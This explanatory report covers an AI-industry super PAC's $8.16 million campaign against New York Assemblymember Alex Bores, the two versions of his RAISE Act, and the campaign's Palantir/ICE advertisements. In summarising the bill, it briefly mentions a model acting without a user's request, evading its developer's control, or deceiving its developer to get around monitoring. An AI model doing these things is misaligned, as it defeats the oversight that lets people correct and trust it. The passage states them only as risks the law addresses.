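# The Leading the Future super PAC's campaign against Alex Bores over New York's RAISE Act

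## Who paid for the campaign and why Bores was the target

In November 2025 Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by AI investors and executives, picked Alex Bores as the first candidate it would try to defeat. Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, was running for Congress in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan. He had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models. The group then spent $8.16 million against him. He came second in the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026, behind Micah Lasher, a fellow Assemblymember who had co-sponsored the bill.

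### Leading the Future and its donors

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts for or against candidates but cannot give them money or coordinate with their campaigns, as SiliconANGLE explained in *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025). It must report its donors and payments to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which regulates campaign finance, and those reports make it possible to trace most of the money in this race.

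Leading the Future registered on 15 August 2025 and launched publicly ten days later, announcing more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz; Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna; the investor Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir, Bores's former employer; the AI search company Perplexity; and the investor Ron Conway.

Two thirds of the lead committee's money came from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, and nearly all the rest came from the Brockmans. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), which covers August to December 2025, lists donations only from Andreessen Horowitz ($25 million), the Brockmans ($12.5 million each) and Perplexity ($100,000). *Leading the Future*, by the campaign finance tracker Citation Needed, reports that the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz,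 gave another $25 million in February 2026, and puts the committee's total for the election cycle at $75.1 million. Conway and Lonsdale gave far less, and gave it to affiliates. NOTUS found $500,000 from Conway and $250,000 from a Lonsdale company in the early filings.

A spokesperson for the group gave a higher fundraising total, $125 million, according to Rozen's February 2026 report for Reuters. The gifts listed in a legal complaint from the watchdog group Campaign Legal Center add up to almost exactly that, but only because the list includes the same $50 million twice, once under Andreessen Horowitz and once under its two founders. Without the duplicate, the total is again $75.1 million. The remaining gap might be pledges, or gifts to a part of the network that does not disclose its donors.

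That part is Build American AI, a nonprofit that runs advertising about AI policy. Leading the Future also finances two super PACs that do the electioneering, Think Big in Democratic races and American Mission in Republican ones. This split lets the same donors spend in both parties' primaries. A fourth committee, Building the Future, appeared late in 2026 to support candidates who favour data centers. Think Big did the spending in Manhattan. Transformer's *Think Big* (2026), a page that compiles Think Big's FEC filings, shows that the committee received $24.5 million from Leading the Future and $500,000 from Conway.

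The super PAC's leaders also come from both parties. Josh Vlasto was chief of staff to Andrew Cuomo, the former Democratic governor of New York. Zac Moffatt founded Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, and, according to Fortune (2025), had earlier been a digital director for Mitt Romney's campaign.

Vlasto had also worked for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and Leading the Future copied its design. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the model as building a huge fund, punishing candidates who want regulations the industry dislikes, and giving generously to allies and potential allies in both parties. The crypto industry's super PACs spent more than $130 million in 2024, according to NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*, and helped unseat Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. Conway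 had given Fairshake $500,000 but then broke with it, in an angry email, over its plans to campaign against Brown. Sludge (2025) remarked that he seemed to have "mended fences" with Andreessen and Horowitz for the sake of AI.

### Why this candidate and this seat

Bores was 35 and had grown up in Manhattan. After Cornell, he worked at Palantir from 2014 to 2019, earned a master's degree in computer science through Georgia Tech's online program, and held jobs at several startups. He ran for the Assembly in 2022, arguing that somebody in the state capital should know how technology works. He won the primary by fewer than 500 votes and went on to win the seat. In June 2025, the legislature passed his RAISE Act by wide margins.

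Jerry Nadler, who had represented the West Side of Manhattan in Congress for more than three decades, announced his retirement in September, and Bores entered the race to replace him. Nadler's district, NY-12, has more than six registered Democrats for every Republican, so the Democratic primary effectively decides who wins the seat.

On Monday 17 November 2025, Moffatt and Vlasto of Leading the Future said they would spend millions of dollars to sink Bores's campaign and gave his bill as the reason (CNBC, 2025).

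Several things made the race attractive to Leading the Future. New York was one of the four states where the group had said it would start work, along with California, Illinois and Ohio, because legislators there were writing AI bills. Many people regarded Bores's bill as the furthest-reaching in the country. Manhattan is full of journalists, so whatever happened to him would get noticed, which matters if part of the purpose is to deter other politicians. Eight Democrats ended up on the ballot, so a typical candidate would lose even without a campaign against them. A person familiar with AI political spending told Politico anonymously, "Defeat one of eight candidates and call it a victory" (*The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning*, 2026).

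Timing may also have been a factor. Think Big's first advertisement against Bores came out in December, when Governor Kathy Hochul had not yet decided whether to sign the RAISE Act and was rumored to be planning to weaken it. Whether or not anyone intended it, attacking the bill's sponsor then also sent a message to the governor.

### The money against him

The group spent a total of $8.16 million to defeat Bores, about 70% of it in the last eight weeks before the vote. It had spent about $1.3 million by mid-February 2026, Politico found in the FEC filings, and a little over $2.4 million by the end of April.

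In *Alex Bores*, an article The Nation published a week before the primary, Bores (2026) recalls a call on 16 November warning him that the group would spend "millions", and a clarification three weeks later that this meant at least $10 million. The reported spending was about $1.8 million less than that, but it would not include any spending on "issue" advertisements about Bores by a nonprofit such as Build American AI. A nonprofit can run advertisements that name a candidate without filing the reports a super PAC files, provided it avoids phrases like "vote against".

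The $8.16 million Think Big spent against Bores was exceptional by the group's own standards, at 43% of everything it spent on advertising and similar work for or against candidates. The committee supported sixteen other Democrats, and the most it spent on any of them was $1.43 million, for Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois. Bores was the only candidate it opposed. Citation Needed counts $37.6 million in spending by the whole Leading the Future network across 50 races, and to the nearest hundred thousand dollars, all of the negative spending went to NY-12.

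### The money for him, and for Lasher

Bores had defenders. In mid-November 2025 two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, launched Public First to counter Leading the Future. It has a similar structure, with a nonprofit (Public First Action) and three super PACs, one of which, Jobs and Democracy PAC, works in Democratic races. Carson told NOTUS that he didn't want candidates to fear that "the Death Star" would show up if they took on AI policy at all.

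Jobs and Democracy PAC spent about $13.1 million supporting Bores, some $5 million more than Think Big spent attacking him. Other groups also spent money supporting him, including a super PAC funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen. On election night, City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* put total spending by pro-Bores groups at around $18 million. Three days later, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) put it at $19 million. By these estimates, groups outside Public First spent five or six million dollars.

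Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, for whom Lasher had once worked, put $10 million into a super PAC supporting Lasher. This money had no evident connection with AI. On AI money alone, Bores's side outspent his attackers by more than two to one. But if Bloomberg's $10 million is added to Think Big's $8 million, the outside money that hurt Bores roughly equals the outside money that helped him.

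Press accounts of the primary give three different totals, and all three can be right, because they count different groups.

| Total | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $21.3 million | Sledge | Leading the Future's network against Bores and Public First's network for him |
| About $27 million | Rogelberg | The same two networks, plus the other super PACs that backed Bores over AI safety |
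| More than $39 million | Campbell and Wuthmann | All outside spending in the race, including Bloomberg's $10 million |

The last figure comes from *Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat* (Campbell and Wuthmann, 2026). Adding Bloomberg's money to Rogelberg's total gives $37 million, so about $2 million must have come from groups that none of these accounts list separately.

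None of the three totals includes direct donations to Bores's campaign. Politico reported that in the last quarter of 2025 he raised around $420,000 from donors with ties to AI safety groups and another $364,000 from employees of the major AI labs.

### How far OpenAI and Anthropic were involved

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have paid for the advertising, though much of the coverage treated the race as a contest between the two companies. City & State wrote of the "Open AI-linked" Think Big and of "Anthropic-linked" super PACs, labels that have some basis, and Lasher addressed "the two big AI companies" in his victory speech.

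OpenAI does not appear among the donors to Leading the Future. The $25 million came from Greg and Anna Brockman personally. The company still has substantial links to the super PAC, because Greg Brockman is its president, Andreessen Horowitz is one of its investors, and its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, held talks with Andreessen Horowitz before the launch. But if the super PAC has to be identified with a single backer, Andreessen Horowitz is the better choice because it gave twice as much as the Brockmans.

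Anthropic, by contrast, did give money, and the question is what that money could be spent on. In February 2026 it announced a $20 million donation to the nonprofit Public First Action (Anthropic, 2026). The announcement did not mention elections, but reporters understandably assumed the money would support candidates. Bloomberg Government (2026) ran the headline "Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety."

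The conclusion was wrong. In April a spokesperson disclosed that Anthropic had barred the use of its donation to influence federal elections, as Transformer reported in *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. The company said so only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the law that forbids government contractors to make political contributions. Until then neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had corrected the press, and Transformer thought that the misunderstanding had probably helped Public First, by making it look like a match for Leading the Future. In July, when it gave a second $20 million, Anthropic (2026) stated the limit publicly and in broader terms: neither donation could go towards helping or hurting a candidate at any level of government, from Congress down to local office. (The second gift came after the primary, so it has no bearing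 on NY-12.)

The restriction does not make the "Anthropic-linked" label entirely false. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First network. A restricted gift can also help with elections indirectly, because if one donor covers a nonprofit's educational work, the nonprofit can spend other donors' money on politics. Tax rules strengthen this effect because they generally require a nonprofit of this type to spend less than half its money on campaigns, so each extra dollar spent on education lets it spend more on campaigns. It is hard to tell how much this mattered in practice. Public First Action had other large donors by then. It said it had raised more than $80 million by 30 June, and Axios reported in *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) that Anthropic's share was still the original $20 million.

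### The complaint about shell companies

The filings show who supplied Think Big's money much more clearly than who received it. On 5 May 2026, Campaign Legal Center asked the FEC to investigate Think Big and American Mission for hiding the businesses they were paying. According to Campaign Legal Center's *Complaint* (2026), Think Big had by then spent $6.7 million, 96.8% of it on payments to Lantern Production Consultants LLC, and American Mission had paid 94.4% of its money to Summit Ridge Media Group LLC.

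Both companies were formed in Delaware on 30 October 2025. Both list a rented Nevada mailbox as their address, and neither has a website or any known client outside the Leading the Future network. Yet Think Big reported buying from Lantern research, polling, television and digital advertising, direct mail and text messages. Campaign Legal Center argues that no new company with one customer does all of that, and that Lantern must be passing the money on to established firms whose names should be public.

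Whether this breaks the law depends on how independent the companies are. Under a 1983 FEC opinion, a committee need not list its vendor's subcontractors if the vendor is a separate business, bargains with the committee at arm's length and expects to have other clients. Campaign Legal Center says that Lantern and Summit Ridge meet none of these conditions, and it cites past cases in which the FEC acted against campaigns that routed payments through a go-between. But the evidence is circumstantial, and the group concedes in its complaint that public records do not show whether either company has its own officers or employees. In an earlier case, three commissioners voted to dismiss a similar complaint, arguing that a committee must name subcontractors only when the vendor is a mere conduit.

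Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* suggests two possible reasons for a super PAC to hide its vendors. The firms may not have wanted publicity for working against AI regulation, or they may have feared trouble with their own party for joining an operation that works for both parties.

The FEC has not been able to take up the complaint because it needs four commissioners to open an investigation or impose a penalty, and it had lost its quorum a year before the complaint arrived. Shana Broussard, one of the two remaining commissioners, wrote in her *Statement on One Year Without Quorum* (2026), "Optimally, the Commission should have six commissioners, but we'll take four." Greenwood (2026) reported in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* that the Senate was due to vote on 7 December 2026 on two nominees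 who would restore the quorum. They would face a backlog of more than 300 enforcement matters.

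## What the super PAC said about the RAISE Act

Leading the Future said it opposed Bores because of the RAISE Act. That name has referred to two quite different texts, and several of the group's criticisms fit one much better than the other. The legislature passed the June version in 2025. Governor Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that lawmakers would replace its text. Here, "the signed version" means the replacement.

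### The two versions of the bill

The June version would have applied to only a few companies. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a "frontier model" as one trained using more than 10²⁶ computational operations and over $100 million worth of computing power. A model "distilled" from one of these, meaning trained on the larger model's outputs, also counted if that training used over $5 million worth of computing power. The bill covered "large developers", which were companies that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent over $100 million in total on training such models.

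Before releasing a frontier model, a large developer had to write a safety protocol, publish it with redactions for things like trade secrets, and send a copy to the state's attorney general and homeland security division. The protocol had to explain how the company tested for "critical harm" and reduced the risk of it. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a model that either helped someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or, with no meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it.

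Besides requiring paperwork, the bill barred developers from releasing a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It also required them to report a "safety incident" within 72 hours, even if nobody had been harmed. Such incidents included theft of the model, a critical failure of its safety controls, or the model acting without a user's request, provided that the event gave "demonstrable evidence" of a greater risk of critical harm.

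Hochul sent back her redraft in December. People who had read it told Axios (*N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, 2025) that she had replaced the original with text almost identical to SB 53, the transparency law California adopted in September. The New York Law Journal (2025) noted that she often works this way, agreeing to sign a bill if lawmakers amend it immediately. The table compares the June version with the amending text from the New York State Senate.

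| | June version | Signed version |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Developers of frontier models with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Scale of harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
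| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including for many warning signs | Within 72 hours, mostly for events that have already hurt someone |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | No ban |
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start date | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

The core transparency requirements survived largely intact, as the law firm Morrison Foerster wrote in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, but the signed version dropped the ban on risky releases, the only part of the bill that could have stopped a company from doing something. Under the signed version, a large developer must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and follow it, but the company picks the standards. Developers below the revenue threshold still have to publish a basic report on each new model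 and report incidents, but only large developers can be fined.

The amendment made the bill stricter in a few places. It lowered the number of casualties that counts as a catastrophe, added the risk of a model evading its developer's control, and created a state office that can write further rules.

### The statement and the first advertisement

Leading the Future announced its campaign in November 2025, before Hochul had changed the bill, so Moffatt and Vlasto were criticising the June version. In a statement quoted by CNBC, they called it "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic" and argued that such laws would hold the country back and help China get ahead in AI. They wanted "one clear and consistent national regulatory framework" instead.

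Think Big's first advertisement followed in December. In it, Think Big said that Bores "wants Albany bureaucrats regulating AI" and that his bill "creates a chaotic patchwork of state rules", and predicted that the bill would stifle innovation, eliminate jobs in the state and leave the public unprotected (quoted in Slashdot, *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election*). Think Big spent nearly $120,000 airing it (City & State, 2026), about 1.5% of what the group eventually spent against Bores.

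*New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*, published by Transformer, quotes one person who had read Hochul's redraft and thought the pressure had worked on her: "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her." The advertisement probably came too late to cause the redraft, since both came out in the same week, but the November announcement could have caused it.

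Donors on the other side also gave to Hochul. Bores held a fundraiser that raised $250,000 for her, and the watchdog group LittleSis found at least $202,000 in donations to her from people with ties to AI, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the effective altruism movement. Her office told Transformer that donations have no effect on government decisions.

### Whether the bill adds to a patchwork

In November 2025 this was a fair criticism. California already had SB 53, and the June version differed from it in the ban on risky releases, the broader incident reports and the much higher fines. (New York's legislature could hardly have matched SB 53, since it passed its own bill three months before California's became law.)

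Bores accepted part of the super PAC's argument. In an NPR interview that WUSF (2025) carried, he agreed that fifty state standards and no federal one could in theory hamper development, but said that so far California had one standard and New York had one pending. He wanted a national law, which Leading the Future said it wanted too.

Hochul's redraft removed most of the conflict with California's SB 53. In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) found that the signed version often copies SB 53 word for word and that the core transparency requirements are identical. They concluded that developers were "not yet facing the substantial additional compliance burden" that supporters of preemption (a federal law overriding state ones) had expected. New York can also let developers meet its incident-reporting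 rule by complying with an equivalent federal rule, if one is ever adopted.

The New York and California laws still differ. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident in New York and 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). In New York, large developers must also file a disclosure statement naming their main owners and pay for the office that oversees them. These requirements add work, but a company that reports every incident within 72 hours will also meet California's deadline. The laws could diverge more later if the New York office uses its power to add requirements.

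Illinois is a better example of a patchwork than New York. In July 2026 it adopted a similar law that also requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. It was the first state to require this, as Morrison Foerster reported in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An annual audit is a much larger addition than a shorter deadline. City Journal (2026) also counted more than 180 AI bills that New York legislators had introduced in the first three months of 2026, on subjects from algorithmic pricing to journalism. So there is reason to worry about state AI laws multiplying, but the signed RAISE Act is a poor example of the problem.

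Vlasto seems to have noticed the problem. Early in 2026, in NBC News' *The candidate at the center of the brewing midterm AI war*, he directed the same criticism at "the original RAISE Act", which he said "was ultimately rejected". Specifying the original was an improvement, but "rejected" was misleading because both houses had passed the bill before Hochul negotiated a weaker version.

### Innovation and jobs

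A coalition of groups opposed to the RAISE Act wrote to legislative leaders in 2025 that the bill would impose "unworkable burdens on technology developers" and hurt the wider technology ecosystem in New York and nationally. The R Street Institute published the letter as *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*.

Although the bill covered only a few giant developers, it could have hurt others, most plausibly through its ban on risky releases. Thousands of businesses build products on frontier models, and they would lose access to a model if its developer delayed it or kept it out of New York for fear of a $30 million fine. The June version did not say how large a risk had to be to count as "unreasonable". The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, complained in *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* that this gave the attorney general "extraordinary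 discretion". Developers who publish their models for anyone to download had a particular reason to worry, because under the bill they were expected to consider what strangers might do by modifying a model. But the bill held a developer responsible for someone else's misuse only if the misuse was a foreseeable and probable consequence of the developer's actions and the developer could reasonably have prevented it.

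This is a serious argument against the June version, but it has little force against the signed version, which has no such ban. The signed version's fines are also much less threatening, since a first fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, which starts at $500 million.

Another common argument from opponents, that the bill would directly burden small companies, was wrong about both versions. The American Innovators Network, an industry group, warned in *Protect New York's Tech Economy* that the bill would "crush small startups with compliance burdens". The June version imposed no duties on a startup that had not spent $100 million on training frontier models. *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a close reading of the bill, responded to a similar claim about 9,000 startups by noting that "exactly zero" of them would have to do anything. The signed version also exempts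 companies that only use other developers' models or build applications on them, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explained in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Marc Alessi, who runs a New York association of business incubators, pointed out in *New York needs balance in AI* that 400,000 people in the state work in high-tech jobs. That figure shows how much is at stake if the critics are right, but it doesn't estimate how many jobs the bill would eliminate. Nobody has been able to test the forecast of job losses, because the June version never took effect and the signed version doesn't take effect until January 2027.

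### China, expertise and safety

The claim that the RAISE Act helps China is also a forecast, and it depends on the previous one. If the bill does not slow American developers much, it cannot help their Chinese competitors much. A ban on releasing some models might have delayed American companies, but a duty to publish safety plans, which the largest companies were already doing, would burden them very little. Both versions also cover any frontier model operating in New York, wherever its developer is based, so a large Chinese company selling there would face the same rules, though it could ignore them at home. The City Journal article makes the argument about New York's AI bills as a whole, which is more believable, since 180 bills could add up to a real burden even if this one does not.

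"Uninformed" is the weakest of the charges. Bores has a master's degree in computer science, and he told CNBC that he had sent drafts to all the major developers for comment. According to TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*, he consulted OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, and dropped a requirement for third-party safety audits because the industry would not accept it. That is his own account, but the June version does not contain an audit requirement. None of this proves that he wrote a good bill, since the developers may have explained their objections well and failed to persuade him.

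Think Big also claimed that the bill would fail to keep people safe. This is consistent with the complaint that the bill was too strict, since a law can be both expensive and useless. But the criticism fits the signed version better than the June version, which Think Big was attacking. The June version would have let the state learn of many dangerous failures before anyone was hurt, and go to court to stop a release. Under the signed version, most reports will arrive after an injury or a death. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Phillips-Robins and Singer point out that neither New York's law nor California's specifies how officials should analyse the reports they receive, and they think enforcement will determine whether the laws achieve anything or are merely symbolic.

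### The "doomer" charge and Sam Bankman-Fried

Think Big also used its first advertisement to attack Bores's supporters, saying he was "backed by groups funded by convicted felon Sam Bankman-Fried". Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and a jury convicted him of fraud in 2023. Before that he was the best-known donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they will do the most good. Many of its members think AI could threaten human survival.

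Think Big returned to the theme in March 2026. *The Industry That Shared SBF's Donor Circles Is Now Using His Name* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reported that its mailers linked Bores's campaign to associates of Bankman-Fried. The Bores campaign also complained of mailers that called him a "doomer", a dismissive word for someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe, according to *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, an appeal by one of his donors on the Effective Altruism Forum.

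Bores does seem to have ties to these circles. He raised $420,000 in late 2025 from donors tied to AI safety groups. Transformer's *Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving* lists $95,190 in donations to him from staff of Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work formerly called Open Philanthropy. A commenter on a second appeal on the forum, *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, praised the "great EA-minded staff around him", referring to effective altruism.

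The donations show that many people who fear an AI catastrophe wanted Bores in Congress. The law caps each person's gifts at $7,000 for the primary and general election together, so $420,000 requires at least sixty donors. The donations do not show that he had taken Bankman-Fried's money. FTX collapsed in November 2022, almost three years before Bores entered the race. Bankman-Fried had earlier financed various AI safety organisations, which is probably what Think Big meant by "groups funded by" him, but that link is very distant. The donations also date from late 2025, so they cannot have paid for a bill that passed in June.

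The gifts from AI company staff fit the "doomer" label even less well. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows the following totals, which run to the end of March 2026:

| Employer | Donations to Bores | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 56 | $186,000 |
| Google | 30 | $73,800 |
| OpenAI | 21 | $57,500 |
| Microsoft | 8 | $23,000 |
| Meta | 7 | $16,250 |

(These add up to slightly less than the $364,000 that Politico counted for a shorter period, so the two must have counted differently.) Anthropic's employees gave the most by far, but employees of its competitors gave too. The local news site Mission Local found that OpenAI's top-donating employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him, while the company's president was helping to pay for the campaign to defeat him. Some of these donors may well be very worried about AI, though they also build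 it for a living.

Bores's position is more moderate than "doomer" suggests. His bill is about mass-casualty disasters, so he evidently takes them seriously, but he told NBC News that no particular future for AI was "preordained" and that the country should prepare for progress to slow down as well as speed up. His AI platform included less red tape for data centres that run on renewable energy.

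### Bores's claims about the bill

Leading the Future says it supports AI regulation but that Congress should take the lead, Fortune (2026) reported, and Vlasto told CNBC that it was urgent for lawmakers to get the regulatory structure right. These statements contradict Bores, who told NBC News that his opponents "actively advocate against any standard whatsoever" and called them "clearly liars". To show that they were lying, he would need evidence of what they privately wanted.

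Bores had a better argument, which was that if Congress overrode the states without imposing duties of its own, there would be no standard at all, whatever Leading the Future intended. The framework in the group's November statement was supposed to strengthen the economy, create jobs, support communities and protect users, but those goals did not make clear what an AI developer would have to do. Attempts in Congress to bar state AI regulation had failed twice in 2025. Bores told NPR that Washington should not stop states from acting because it couldn't "get our act together to pass one law".

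He also said that the act held developers to "things they had already committed to publicly", as The Cornell Daily Sun reported in *NY Assemblyman Alex Bores 13 Architect of AI Regulation Bill Mounts Run* (2025). This is roughly true of the main requirement in the signed version, whose preamble acknowledges that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily. The requirements to report incidents to the state and pay for a regulator are new. The claim understates the June version. A company that promises to hold back dangerous models still decides for itself which models are dangerous. The June version would have let the attorney general challenge that decision in court, which was one of opponents' main objections.

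A week before the primary, Bores called the RAISE Act "the strongest AI-safety law in the country" in The Nation. That is a stretch for the signed version, though it would have suited the June version. The New York Law Journal judged that the signed act "does not advance substantively further" than California's SB 53. New York's law has a shorter reporting deadline and an office that can write new rules, while California's added protections for whistleblowers at AI companies. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* called the act "one of the strongest" and reported that Bores's team called it a "first step". When Bores wrote, California's law was already in force and New York's was six months from taking effect.

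## The advertisements about Palantir and ICE

Think Big's second advertisement, a 30-second spot from late January 2026, came six weeks after its first. It dropped the RAISE Act and attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data analytics company whose clients include US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The narrator said Bores had earned hundreds of thousands of dollars by "building and selling the tech for ICE" and "powering their deportations". The spot also showed an image of his LinkedIn page, as Wright described in *How allies of AI are ramping up their political donations*, a CNN report. "ICE is powered by Bores' tech," the narrator said. "Manhattan is smarter than that." Think Big had soon spent $326,000 on the spot, nearly three times what it had spent airing the first one.

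Earlier that winter, Bores had said he was sure the group wouldn't "come after me on AI", because polls showed broad support for AI safety rules, and that he expected attacks on some higher-profile issue. The group did attack him on AI in its first advertisement, but switched to a higher-profile issue in its second. Vlasto gave a purely tactical reason for the switch. "In a Democratic primary, that's going to be a potent issue," he said in *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning*, adding that the group would run whatever campaign was most effective.

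The timing favored an attack over ICE, because federal agents had just killed two people in Minneapolis and most of the Democrats running in NY-12 wanted to abolish the agency. Palantir was causing trouble for other Democrats too. In Colorado, Senator John Hickenlooper and Representative Jason Crow promised tens of thousands of dollars to immigrant rights groups to offset past donations from Palantir employees. In the district next to Bores's, an unrelated super PAC attacked candidate Brad Lander for keeping New York City's money invested in the company.

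### What Bores did at Palantir

City & State's *Alex Bores' work at Palantir complicates his anti-ICE stance* reports that Bores joined Palantir as a data scientist in November 2014 and left in March 2019, by which time he was one of a few people leading its work for the federal government. Bores does not dispute this. The sum in the advertisement is plausible as a data scientist's total pay for more than four years at a technology company, but nothing in the reporting ties any of it to ICE.

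Bores has said since at least 2022 that he never worked on the ICE contract. The evidence for this is mostly his own statements. Palantir's records could probably confirm or refute it, but the company did not respond to CNN's request for comment. City & State reported that he worked on contracts with the Department of Justice and Veterans Affairs, and reported no evidence that he worked for ICE.

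Bores gave his fullest account of the Justice Department work in an April interview with Klein (2026) for the New York Times podcast *Why Are Palantir and OpenAI Scared of Alex Bores?* Under the contract, he said, Palantir and the department had to agree on three types of case for the software to handle. When Trump's appointees took over in early 2017, he asked what they wanted to work on. He agreed to their first two choices, the opioid epidemic and violent crime, but refused the third, civil immigration, as the contract allowed. If this is accurate, he turned down the kind of work that Think Big accused him of doing. The contract could confirm that he was allowed to refuse, but probably not that he did.

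A campaign spokesperson told City & State that a 2018 patent naming Bores covered a database system that Palantir used to read big banks' loan records for the Justice Department, not ICE. Patent Leaderboard's *Alexander Bores* lists two Palantir patents under his name, both for a system that searches documents across several databases. The patent office granted them in 2021 and 2023, so 2018 may be the year of an application. Each has more than a dozen other inventors. A patent shows that he helped design some of Palantir's technology, but not which customers used it.

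Think Big's claims about Palantir itself were better supported. According to the company's internal wiki, published in 404 Media's *This Is Palantir's Justification for Building ICE's Master Database*, Palantir began working with ICE in autumn 2010, four years before Bores joined. Early in Trump's first term, Palantir said that it worked only with Homeland Security Investigations, the part of ICE that focuses on trafficking and terrorism, and not with Enforcement and Removal Operations, which deports people. But in 2017, while Bores was still at Palantir, The Intercept reported that the deportation arm was also using the company's case management system.

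ICE did use Palantir's technology for deportations while Bores was at the company, but Think Big never showed that this was "Bores' tech". A software company can reuse one team's code for another team's client, but nobody has produced evidence that it happened here. The present tense in "is powered by" is also a stretch, because he had left almost seven years earlier.

A more accurate attack was available. Bores helped run the federal business of a company that served ICE, and he stayed for about two years after its work there became controversial. Kirsten John Foy, who leads the civil rights group Arc of Justice, argued along these lines in January, saying that New York could not reject ICE while electing people whose careers were "deeply embedded in the very machinery that sustains it". (Foy did not answer when City & State asked whether he was working with a rival candidate or a PAC.)

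### Why he left

Bores says he quit because of the ICE contract. By his account, he and other employees wanted Palantir to write a ban on deportation work into it, and executives made clear that they would renew it without one. The order of events matters here:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | By his account, Bores refuses immigration work on the Justice Department contract |
| 2017 | The Intercept reports that ICE's deportation arm is using Palantir's system |
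| Late 2017 | Bores starts helping to lead Palantir's federal partnerships |
| March 2019 | Bores leaves for Merlon.ai, which makes anti-money-laundering software for banks |
| August 2019 | ICE renews its contract with Palantir |
| Early 2022 | Bores launches his campaign for the State Assembly |

Bores left Palantir five months before it renewed its ICE contract, so he cannot have been reacting to the signing. His spokesperson, Alyssa Cass, said he had expected the renewal, which fits his claim that the executives had already decided. He had also lined up his new job before leaving, so his short version, that he quit "over its ICE contract", makes the departure sound more sudden than it was.

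The two years before that are harder to explain. Employees and outsiders were already calling on Palantir to drop ICE. Politico reported that he held the role for nearly a year and a half, which puts its start in late 2017 and suggests that he took on more responsibility for federal work after the controversy began. He told Klein that employees without clearance for the ICE project couldn't always see what was happening on it, which may be true, but The Intercept's report was public. Perhaps he stayed because he hoped to win the safeguards and left when he lost. When City & State asked how he had objected internally, he gave no details beyond conversations with colleagues.

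Cass also said in Bores's favour that he gave up an offer of stock options and declined to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Declining to sign would be a little unusual. GBH's *Former Palantir workers condemn company's work with Trump administration* (2025) reports that Palantir asks most departing employees to sign agreements not to disparage it. Bores has criticised the company freely since, but that doesn't show what he was thinking in 2019.

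In February 2026 Bloomberg published a different account. As Klein summarised it, Bores attributed his departure to burnout and too much travel in his exit interview, days after human resources had warned him about sexually explicit comments to a co-worker. Bores told Klein that no harassment claim had been made against him and that the episode was not why he left. He said he had repeated an odd story from a client's presentation about how people use tissues, that human resources spoke to him once and dropped it, and that he had been interviewing elsewhere for months. He also said the reporter told him she had not seen the exit interview notes and that Palantir executives had described them to her.

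If that last point is right, the burnout claim comes from executives of a company he had publicly attacked. Either way, the claim would not disprove his account, because people often have several reasons for leaving a job, and many would rather mention travel than ethics when they resign.

### The letters to Think Big and the television stations

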